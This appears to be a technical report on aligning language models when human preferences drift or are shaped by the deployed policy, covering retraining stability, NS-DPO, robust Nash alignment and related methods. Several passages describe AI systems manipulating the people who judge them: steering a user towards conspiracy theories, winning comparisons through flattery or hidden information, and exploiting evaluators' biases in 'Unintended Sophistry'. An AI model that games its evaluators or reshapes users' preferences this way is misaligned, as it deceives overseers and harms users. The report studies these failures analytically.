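If L is less than τ, retraining brings any two different policies closer together. There can be only one stable policy, because retraining would leave two stable policies unchanged and the distance between them would not shrink. Retraining converges to this policy from any starting point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most L/τ. With τ = 0.1 and L = 0.05, moving ten percentage points of probability from one response to another changes any preference by at most one percentage point. Eight rounds of retraining then reduce the largest possible distance,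 which is 2, to less than 0.01.

The condition resembles the one for prediction, where retraining converges if a ratio ρ is below 1. This ratio measures how strongly the data respond to the model, relative to the curvature of the loss. Anagnostides and colleagues show that just above that threshold, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard, even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly. PPAD-hard means as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known fast algorithm. Their theorem is about the worst case in many dimensions, so it doesn't show that stable language-model policies are hard to find. It does rule out a general method that is fast for every such problem, unless all PPAD problems can be solved quickly.

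### A population that likes what it sees

Take two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, and suppose that

P_π(a ≻ b) = 1/2 + 0.8·(π(a) − 1/2).

People who see both responses equally often are evenly split. If the policy always gives a, 90 per cent come to prefer a. Here L is 0.4, four times τ, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply. A stable policy has to satisfy

log(π(a)/π(b)) = 8·(π(a) − 1/2),

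which has three solutions, at about 98 per cent a, 50 per cent a and 2 per cent a. The middle one meets the definition of a stable policy, but retraining moves away from it, because each round roughly doubles a small departure from 50 per cent.

If the sign is reversed, people tire of what they see. The only stable policy is then 50–50, but each full retraining overshoots it by more than the last. The table shows both populations, starting from a policy that gives response *a* 51 per cent of the time.

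| Rounds of full retraining | How often the policy gives a, if people like what they see | How often the policy gives a, if people tire of what they see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 51% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 58% | 42% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 7 | 96% | 4% |
| 8 | 98% | 98% |
| 9 | 98% | 2% |

Smaller steps fix the second problem. If the developer deploys every Nash-MD update and lets people react before the next one, a small departure from 50 per cent is multiplied by about 1 − 0.3η at each step, where η is the step size. At η = 0.1 the departure shrinks by 3 per cent per step, and any η below about 6.7 leads to the 50–50 policy from any starting point. Full retraining corresponds to η = 10, where the factor is −2. Retraining on the average preferences from all rounds so far also stops the swings. The old comparisons steady the training here because they record how people reacted to the opposite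 policy, although such comparisons are misleading when preferences drift.

Small steps don't help the first population, because its factor is 1 + 0.1η, which exceeds 1 for every step size. A policy that starts with 51 per cent on a ends with nearly 98 per cent on a, and one that starts with 49 per cent on a ends with nearly 98 per cent on b.

The feedback can even preserve a response that people would otherwise like less. Suppose that 55 per cent of people prefer response b after seeing both responses equally often, and exposure has the same effect as before. A policy that gives response a about 96 per cent of the time is still stable. Under that policy, 82 per cent of people prefer a, so each new round of comparisons would appear to confirm that the developer had chosen well.

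A stronger penalty would leave the original population with only the 50–50 policy. For this, τ must be at least 0.2, or more than 0.4 to satisfy the general condition. At 0.4, a response that everyone prefers, whatever the policy, appears only 78 per cent of the time. Anagnostides and colleagues warn of the same difficulty in prediction, where extra regularisation can remove desirable equilibria.

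### Why win rates cannot choose between stable policies

The two policies at 98 per cent give most people opposite responses, so a developer would want a reason to choose one of them, but the preference game doesn't provide one. A developer could judge each policy by its lowest payoff against any rival, under the preferences that the policy itself produces. No policy's lowest payoff can exceed 1/2, because a rival can always copy the policy, and both then receive 1/2. Every stable policy reaches exactly 1/2 because it is an equilibrium under its own preferences. All stable policies are therefore optimal by this standard, including the 50–50 policy that retraining moves away from.

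In prediction, a loss measures how well each model does, so the stable model can be compared with the optimal one and may be worse. Farina and Perdomo point to constructed cases in which the stable model is the worst possible. A win rate measures only how two responses compare with each other, so it can stay the same when both get better or both get worse.

Mandal and colleagues give an example that shows what comparisons leave out. With illustrative numbers, suppose a policy gives *a* with probability *p* and *b* otherwise, and people's satisfaction is 0.5 − 0.2*p* when they receive *a* and 0.5 + 0.2*p* when they receive *b*. People like *b* more whenever the policy gives any *a*, so the only stable policy always gives *b*, and average satisfaction is 0.5. A policy that gives *a* a quarter of the time achieves 0.525, because occasionally receiving *a* makes people appreciate *b*. But comparisons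 show only that people prefer *b*, which favors removing *a* altogether. To find the better policy, a developer would need a measure of satisfaction that is comparable across policies.

### No-regret training and the policy that was never deployed

Self-play with a no-regret algorithm still has a guarantee when preferences respond to the policy. The inequality that holds under drift holds for any sequence of preference functions, including one in which each P_t depends on the policy p_t. Farina and Perdomo prove the corresponding result for prediction. If a no-regret algorithm produces a sequence of models, a random draw from that sequence is approximately stable, however people respond. This means that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data that the sequence produced. A second theorem allows the data to depend on every model deployed so far, for example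 when a listener's taste reflects years of recommendations.

In the preference game, the result assumes that people react to the one policy drawn, so whether it applies depends on how the developer uses the saved policies. Suppose half of the saved policies always give a and half always give b. If the developer deploys one of them for a year, people who like what they see come to prefer its response. If the developer instead draws a saved policy for each reply, people see an even mix and remain evenly split.

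As under drift, the comparison with a fixed policy q uses the preferences that people developed under p₁, …, p_T, not those they would have developed under q. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) defines stability with the same kind of comparison, and notes that the comparison policy "does not receive its own performative effect".

Policy regret includes this effect. It compares what the learner achieved with what q would have achieved if the learner had used q from the start. The definition is straightforward for a loss or a satisfaction score. In self-play, however, policy regret is uninformative if the opponent changes along with the learner, because q would have tied with itself, just as the actual policies did.

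One could instead keep the actual policy as the opponent and use the preferences that q would have produced. In the population that likes what it sees, suppose the policy has settled at giving a 98 per cent of the time. Under current preferences, always giving b would win only about 13 per cent of the time, so ordinary regret does not reveal an alternative. But if the developer had deployed the policy that gives b 98 per cent of the time, people would have come to prefer b, and that policy would beat the present one 87 per cent of the time. If the b policy were the one deployed, the a policy would likewise beat it 87 per cent of the time under the preferences that the a policy would have produced. Because each policy is judged by the preferences it would produce, the two win rates add up to more than 1. The comparison is therefore not antisymmetric, and the proof that a von Neumann winner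 exists no longer applies.

### Conversations and other sequences of decisions

In a conversation, the policy changes both how people judge responses and what they say next. Performative reinforcement learning studies both effects by letting the policy influence the rewards and the probability of moving from one state to another.

Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if a quadratic penalty is strong enough relative to how much rewards and transitions respond to the policy. For example, with ten states, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards that respond at a rate of only 0.01, and transitions that don't respond at all, the theorem requires a penalty strength of about 76,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward can't exceed 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine the policy. The theorem may require a much stronger penalty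 than necessary, and retraining also converged in their simulated grid worlds.

Mixing policies solves less of the problem here than in prediction. Mandal distinguishes two kinds of stability for mixtures. Global stability means that no other policy would do better in the environments the mixture creates. Local stability weights another policy's improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state. A no-regret method achieves local stability without any assumption about how people respond. But Mandal constructs a chain of decisions in which a mixture can be perfectly locally stable while every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. In a chatbot, local stability could miss an improvement that depends on a point in the conversation that the current model rarely reaches.

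If the transitions' response to the policy is bounded, a related method gets close to global stability, and the remaining gap grows with the size of that response. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable when the learner sees only the conversations its own policies produce.

Other work aims directly at the optimal policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives the first method that provably reaches it in polynomial time, provided the penalty outweighs the environment's response. The method estimates how the total reward would change if the developer deployed slightly different policies and let the environment react to each. Ordinary retraining lacks this information because it treats the current environment as fixed. However, when the environment includes people's preferences, the method's estimates also capture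 which policies make people easier to please.

### Whose preferences should judge

Whether that is a success or a failure depends on whose evaluation counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this question in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, a person has a changing cognitive state that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. This state determines how the person evaluates each action, and the system's actions can alter it.

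In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first, Bob never wants to see them and rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates every further exposure at +100. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the developer has to choose which set to use.

- If Bob's initial preferences judge everything, the system leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences, the system works to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in.
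- If his current preferences judge each step, influence pays as soon as the system plans more than two steps ahead, because the later gains exceed the initial loss.
- If his final preferences judge the whole sequence, influence pays even in a single step, since his original objection never counts.

Serving people's initial preferences doesn't always protect them from influence either. Suppose Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him in it.

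The choice of judge also changes the target in the game with responses a and b. People who have used only the 50–50 reference policy are evenly split, so their preferences make that policy the equilibrium. Retraining on current preferences leads to 98 per cent a or 98 per cent b. If the judges are people who have already lived with the new policy, the policy that scores best against the reference policy, after subtracting the usual penalty, gives one response about 99.97 per cent of the time. Retraining takes people's preferences as given in each round, so it changes them only as a side effect. Scoring a policy by the preferences it will produce rewards changing them, which leads to a more extreme policy.

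A shorter planning horizon removes some incentives to influence users but not all of them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets the next click but reduces the user's trust later. A short-sighted system therefore chooses clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not.

They also liken ordinary RLHF for language models to judging by final preferences. A person compares two responses after reading both, so a response can win by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Because this influence happens within a single comparison, a developer could train against a P that looks fixed from round to round and still reward persuasion.

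### Evidence that training shifts judgements

*The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes evidence of this kind of influence from 2024 research on what it calls "Unintended Sophistry". RLHF produced a "performance illusion", in which people's impression of the model's performance diverged from its actual performance. The paper attributes this to the model learning to exploit biases in how people evaluate answers. The finding concerns people's judgements of the answers in front of them. It doesn't show that their preferences were different afterwards, so it supports the concern about persuasion within a comparison more directly than it supports the feedback assumed in P_π.

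The way a developer asks for comparisons can also affect the preferences people state. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) treats stated preferences as something a developer can deliberately influence to fit the model used to interpret them. One of its experiments changes only the question people answer. If such changes work, the effect of a new questionnaire could be mistaken for a response to the policy, so a developer who wants to measure P_π has to keep the questions the same.

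Experiments with a simulated judge can't measure how much a policy changes people's preferences. Wolf and colleagues, for example, used a fixed gold model to label responses, so exposure to a policy could not change its preferences. Estimating the 0.8 in the a–b example would require an experiment in which different groups of people use different policies for some time and then compare the same pairs of responses. Without such an estimate, a developer can't tell whether L is above or below τ, and so whether retraining can end at only one policy or at several.

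### When the change is learning

One reply is that people's preferences ought to change when they learn something. Suppose that programmers at first prefer short code, and a model's explanations teach them that the short version has a security flaw. The policy has then led them to prefer the longer version, and most of them would be glad it did. A developer who kept judging the model by their initial preferences would favor the insecure code. Carroll and colleagues accept this point, and note that beneficial influence may be the main reason to use a tutoring system or therapy chatbot.

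The mathematics can't show whether an influence on preferences is desirable. Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the story in the Bob example, but none of the numbers, can make the same influence seem desirable. Likewise, the equation for P_π(a ≻ b) applies equally to programmers learning to spot a flaw and to café regulars growing used to dark roast.

One proposed rule avoids having to decide which influence is legitimate. A policy passes only if the person would prefer it to having no system at all under every set of preferences they could come to have. The rule permits influence that the person would endorse under all of these preferences, but often permits nothing else. In Bob's case, only inaction passes. In the a–b example, with the reference policy as the alternative, a move towards either option fails under the preferences of people who have come to like the other. The programmers'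 case also fails if people who have never heard of the flaw would still prefer short code.

To help draw the distinction, a developer can give people both responses equally often for a while and then ask them again. In the a–b example, the preference would fade back to an even split, as expected if it came only from exposure. The programmers' preference should survive, because they still know about the flaw. But a false belief could survive too, so it would also help to tell people how the model had influenced them and ask whether they stand by their new preference. The model may have shaped their answer to that question as well, so the developer still needs a comparison group that has not used the model.

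## Methods designed for changing or uncertain preferences

Four recent proposals drop the assumption that one known preference function determines the outcome of every comparison. One gives recent comparisons more weight, and another prepares a policy for every preference function close to the developer's estimate. The other two address the related problems of responses that win on average but lose badly to some rivals, and of labels that differ from those an ideal judge would give.

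### Weighting comparisons by age

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt DPO to datasets that people labelled over a long period. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), needs a time stamp for every comparison. It assumes that preferences at each time step t follow a Bradley–Terry model with its own reward function:

P_t(y ≻ y') = σ(r_t(y) − r_t(y')).

The aim is a policy for the present, step T. As before, let f(y) = log(π(y)/μ(y)). A comparison from step t in which y beat y' adds the loss

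−γ^(T−t−1)·log σ(τ·[f(y) − f(y')]).

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting γ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95 a comparison loses half its weight every 13 or 14 steps. The policy therefore fits an average of past preferences weighted by age, as online IPO does with stored comparisons.

Discounting older comparisons makes the estimate noisier, with no benefit if preferences never changed. If each of 100 steps has the same number of comparisons, a discount of 0.95 per step leaves about as much sampling error as an unweighted fit to 39 of the steps.

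The theory covers policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d known features of the prompt and response. It measures drift by B, an upper limit on the total distance that the best policy's parameters travel over the T steps, and a developer has to know B in advance. The recommended discount is

γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)).

Since B/T is the average drift per step, the fraction forgotten per step is proportional to the square root of the speed of drift, the same rule as in the tracking bound for Nash-MD. With n comparisons spread evenly over time, the trained policy's expected reward under present preferences falls short of the best policy's by at most about

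d·√B·n^(−1/4),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. Halving this bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, compared with four times for standard methods when preferences are fixed. And that holds only while B stays the same. If preferences drift at a constant speed, B grows with the length of the record, and a longer record no longer reduces the bound.

None of this covers cyclic preferences, because the model gives each response a single score at every step and the bound measures success by that score. A developer could use the same age weights in a method for general preferences, but the bound would not apply. Even when every period follows a Bradley–Terry model, the average over periods can contain a cycle, as it did when the rankings of Ada, Ben and Cleo alternated.

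### Tests with simulated drift

Son and colleagues first tested NS-DPO on artificial data with 16 responses and eight parameters. The true parameters stayed constant for 33 steps, rotated for the next 33 and then stayed constant again. NS-DPO ranked more than 80 per cent of new pairs correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97, a range that includes the recommended formula's value of about 0.94. Ordinary DPO did much worse. A version of DPO using only a recent window of data eventually matched NS-DPO, but it learned more slowly and depended more on the choice of window.

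The other experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. One used 10,000 comparisons, labelled by the reward model PairRM up to a certain step and by another reward model, ArmoRM, afterwards. The test used ArmoRM's labels. A discount of 0.95 should help because of the weights it gives the comparisons.

| Step at which the labels change | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of the total weight on new labels |
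|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

When the two reward models disagreed on most of the training pairs, DPO learned the old preferences, and NS-DPO's accuracy was up to 20 points higher. When the labels did not change, the two methods did equally well, so the extra sampling error did not visibly hurt performance.

Another dataset moved gradually from the survey answers of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked over 60 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with about 55 per cent for DPO and IPO. Adding the time step to the prompt did not help DPO much. In a third dataset, the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to safety, and NS-DPO again did better. However, the researchers set γ for that test using the known date of the switch, which a developer would normally have to guess.

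All of these tests measure how well a model ranks pairs of existing responses, not how often people prefer what it writes. The method also trains the model only once, on past data. If preferences keep drifting after deployment, the model won't reflect the changes until the developer retrains it.

### Preparing for every preference function near the estimate

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* tries to prepare for preference changes that are not yet in the data, which a discount cannot respond to. It addresses fragile consensus, where a policy wins under the estimated preferences only because of majorities so slim that sampling noise could explain them. Reversing one such majority can abruptly change which policy wins.

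The method considers every preference function within a set distance of the estimate. For each pair of responses, let p̂ be the estimated probability that the first wins and p the probability under some alternative. The alternative belongs to the ambiguity set if

Σ [p·log(p/p̂) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))] ≤ ρ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses to a prompt and ρ is the radius. Turning an estimated majority of 51 per cent into a tie uses up 0.0002 of the radius. Doing the same to a majority of 75 per cent uses 0.14, about 700 times as much.

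Training then looks for the policy with the highest payoff in the worst case, over all rivals and all preference functions in the set:

max_π min_π' min_P [P(π ≻ π') − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π', μ)].

A small example, worked out here without the penalty, shows the effect. Suppose the estimate is that 51 per cent of people prefer a to b, and the set allows anything from 48 to 54 per cent. In the worst case, always giving a would win only 48 per cent of the time against b. A mixed policy that gives a with probability two-thirds, and b otherwise, is safer. It wins 48.7 per cent of the time against b if support for a is really 48 per cent, and 48.7 per cent of the time against a if support is 54 per cent. No other policy guarantees more. Little is lost if the estimate was right, since the mixed policy then still wins 49.7 per cent of the time against a.

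Hedging also removes the jump at one half. If the set always extends three points either side of the estimate, the probability of a rises steadily from 0 to 100 per cent as the estimate rises from 47 to 53 per cent.

The guaranteed win rate in this example is below half, which is normal. No policy can guarantee more than half, and only a von Neumann winner under every preference function in the set can guarantee half. Such a policy usually does not exist when the functions have different winners. A larger radius therefore protects against more possible preference functions but lowers the guaranteed win rate.

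### A substitute game with four players

Finding the worst case is hard even for a fixed policy. The best rival for any preference function has a simple formula, but substituting it leaves a concave function to minimise over the ambiguity set. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all of them quickly. The penalty on the rival causes this difficulty. Without it, the worst rival would always give a single response, and a developer could solve an easy problem for each response.

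The paper replaces the strict limit on distance with a price for exceeding it. Two players try to raise the payoff: the policy in training and the price λ. Two try to lower it: the rival policy and the preference function. The payoff is the penalised win rate plus

λ·(distance from the estimate − ρ).

The Lagrange multiplier can depend on the rival in the exact problem, but the substitute problem uses the same multiplier against every rival, so its value never exceeds the true worst case. All four players make optimistic updates simultaneously.

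After T updates, the average policy's worst-case payoff falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times 1/√T, plus ρ·λ_min, where λ_min is the smallest value of λ the algorithm allows. The estimate and the radius stay fixed throughout training, so the four players face the same game in every round, and the guarantee for the average policy avoids the problem that drift caused for SPO.

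The extra term can make the guarantee empty, though. The proof requires λ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), so the term is at least ρ/(4τ), which is 0.5 at τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The best worst-case payoff cannot exceed 1/2, and the reference policy's is never below 0, so the reference policy would already meet the bound without any training. The term disappears under the further assumption that the ideal value of λ always lies within the allowed range. When the penalty is weak, the constant in front of 1/√T can also be very large, because it can contain a factor of τ·exp(1/τ), which is about 24 million at τ = 0.05.

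### What the robust policies achieved

The paper reports three sets of experiments, none of which tests the guarantee itself. The simplest uses 60 artificial prompts with three responses each. Preferences among each prompt's responses form a cycle, with one slim majority (51.5 to 54 per cent) and two large ones (75 to 90 per cent). These games are small enough that the researchers could solve the inner problem exactly, without the four-player substitute.

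| Radius in training and evaluation | Gain in worst-case payoff over training on the estimate alone | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 91% |
| 0.2 | 0.031 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.049 | 97% |

Robust training helped on all 60 prompts at each of these radii. But when the true change was small, with a radius of 0.05, the policy trained at 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on every prompt. At the larger radii, the adversary can reverse solid majorities, although the paper describes them as out of its reach. By the paper's own measure of distance, a radius of 0.2 is enough to reverse any majority below about 79 per cent. The gains at 0.2 and 0.4 therefore include protection against much larger changes than the reversal of one slim majority.

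The next experiment used 8,000 film-review openings, each with eight possible continuations. Three simulated groups of annotators preferred detailed, concise or balanced text, and the estimate gave each group equal weight. The researchers then drew 600 other mixes of the groups. The robust policy won at least half its comparisons with the ordinary one under 77 to 99 per cent of these mixes, depending on the two radii. Training with a larger radius did not help, even for mixes far from the estimate.

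Part of this advantage may not come from robustness. Win rates are linear in the mix of groups, so a policy that wins under nearly every mix around the estimate also wins or ties under the estimate. Under the estimated mix, the regularised equilibrium can lose only to a policy that is further from the reference policy. If the ordinary policy had converged to this equilibrium, the robust policy must often have tied with it or moved further from the reference policy.

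In the last experiment, the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen 1.5B, to summarise online posts, with PairRM as the judge. They adapted the method to sampled responses and compared it with Nash-MD-PG. Three language models not used in training judged 1,000 pairs of summaries.

| Judge | Robust policy's win rate, radius 0.01 | Robust policy's win rate, radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% | 62.5% |
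| Gemma 4 | 57.7% | 61.5% |
| Nemotron 3 | 49.2% | 73.2% |

The robust policy won five of the six comparisons and roughly tied the other, but neither radius was better for every judge. As in the summarisation tests of Munos and colleagues, the preferences changed only because a different model did the judging. The researchers also measured cycles, which is rarely done, and found that 1.4 per cent of the triples of summaries they checked were cyclic under PairRM. PairRM is a learned judge, so the rate for people may differ.

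### How large the radius has to be

The guarantee holds only if the preferences people eventually apply lie inside the set, so the radius must cover the sampling error in the estimate and all the drift between the comparisons and when the developer next retrains the model.

The distance grows roughly with the square of the change in each preference. If preferences drift at a constant speed, waiting twice as long between retrainings requires about four times the radius. When drift and sampling error go in the same direction, the radius needed to cover both is larger than the sum of the radii needed for each. Near an even split, a sampling error of three percentage points requires a radius of 0.0018 and a drift of six points requires 0.0072, but the combined change of nine points requires 0.016.

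The number of responses also matters, because one radius covers all pairs. The table, calculated for this report, assumes an estimated even split on every pair. The third column allows for sampling error with 95 per cent confidence when people have compared each pair 100 times. The fourth allows for a drift of six points on every pair, or half a point a month for a year.

| Responses | Pairs | Radius for sampling error | Radius for drift | Highest rate at which one response could beat all others within the drift radius |
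|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 57% |
| 8 | 28 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 62% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 26 | 36 | 90% |

The last column shows a weakness of using a single budget. A set large enough to allow a small change on every pair also contains preference functions that put the whole change on a few pairs. With 100 responses, a developer who expects each preference to move by at most six points has to prepare for a rival response that beats every other response 90 per cent of the time. Separate limits for each pair would rule that out, but the algorithm would have to be modified to use them.

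### Responses that win on average but sometimes fail badly

Horwitz and colleagues propose risk-sensitive preference games, which keep the preference function fixed but change how results are judged. Suppose response A beats each of the opponent's responses 60 per cent of the time, while response B beats half of them 95 per cent of the time and the other half 25 per cent of the time. Both win 60 per cent of the time on average, so the usual formula treats them alike.

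The risk-sensitive version replaces the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, such as conditional value at risk, which is the average over the worst part of the distribution. Over the worst half, A still scores 60 per cent and B only 25. At τ = 0.1, with equal reference probabilities, the best reply to this opponent produces A about 33 times as often as B. The same approach can guard against poor results for particular prompts or groups of annotators.

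Such measures are not linear, and self-play normally relies on linear payoffs. However, adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the measure. Since P(y' ≻ y) = 1 − P(y ≻ y'), the two players' adjusted payoffs differ only by a constant, so one policy can still train against itself.

The adjustment can make the equilibrium more sensitive to changes in preferences. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the policy's log-probabilities move by at most the change in the adjusted win rates divided by τ − 2ℓ, where ℓ measures how strongly the adjustment distorts the game. At τ = 0.1 and ℓ = 0.04, this bound is five times as loose as it is without an adjustment, when ℓ is 0. If ℓ exceeds τ/2, the proof no longer works.

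In experiments on a safety dataset, a response won only if it was both preferred and safer. On the worst 12.5 per cent of randomly chosen prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1 per cent of comparisons, against 27.1 per cent for the same method without the risk adjustment. But the evaluation used only 100 prompts, and the two results overlap within their reported margins of 9.5 and 12.3 points. The experiments also did not test drift, because the judge stayed the same.

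### Labels that depart from an ideal judge

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies changing labels with the opposite aim to NS-DPO. It assumes an ideal judge whose preferences never change and who compares the learner's behaviour with a fixed reference policy's. The learner never sees this judge's answers. In each of K rounds, it receives labels from M sources, such as annotators or reward models. Each source's probabilities may differ from the ideal judge's, as long as the differences add up to at most ω over all rounds.

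Regret is the total shortfall in win rate against the reference policy, as the ideal judge would measure it. A guarantee on regret therefore targets the ideal judge, not the changed one. This is the wrong target if people's preferences have really shifted and the developer wants to follow them.

When the learner already knows how its actions affect the environment, the regret of the proposed algorithm is at most about

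√(K/M) + ω,

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of features. The algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which its model is most uncertain, where biased labels could do the most damage. Pooling all the labels equally can be far worse, with regret of order ω·√K in some cases.

Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100, or one percentage point per round. The corresponding figure for equal pooling is 5,000, or 50 points per round. If every source is permanently off by five points, ω is 500 and the average loss can be about five points, regardless of the number of sources.

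No algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one of two responses by a margin so small that the sources can answer at random without exceeding their budget. If they all do, the labels contain no information about which response is better. The learner then chooses the wrong one about half the time, and its total loss is about ω/2. Like NS-DPO, the theory derives preferences from a reward, so it does not cover cyclic preferences.

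### Which kinds of movement the methods handle

| Method | Estimation error | Drift | Response to the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NS-DPO | Increases it by discounting old data | Follows drift up to the training date | Treats it as drift |
| Robust Nash alignment | Protects against it within the radius | Protects against it within the radius but does not follow it | Protects against it only if the set contains every preference the policy could cause |
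| Risk-sensitive games | Limit how far it moves the equilibrium | Limit how far it moves the equilibrium | Make no allowance for it |
| Deviation budgets | Limit the harm from biased labels | Treat it as error | Treat it as error |

None of the four papers targets policy-dependent preferences. Chen and Huang's method does, but it needs a reward that can be compared across policies, which a preference game does not provide.

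In the population that comes to like what it sees, support for response a ranges from 10 to 90 per cent, depending on how often the policy gives a. A developer who retrains with NS-DPO would treat growing support for a as drift and follow it. An ambiguity set centred on an even split, with a radius of 0.37, contains every preference this population could have. Because the set is symmetric, the robust policy gives each response half the time, which is the stable policy that ordinary retraining moves away from. Without the penalty, its guaranteed win rate is 30 per cent, although people who live with it are evenly split and it would actually win half the time. The guarantee is lower because the worst case uses preferences that only a one-sided policy would produce.

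The robust policy is stable here only because the example is symmetric. Suppose instead that 55 per cent of people prefer b after seeing both responses equally often, so that support for a ranges from 5 to 85 per cent. The robust policy, which has the best worst case over that range, then gives a about 44 per cent of the time. People exposed to that policy prefer b by 60 to 40, so a developer who retrained on their comparisons would move away from it.
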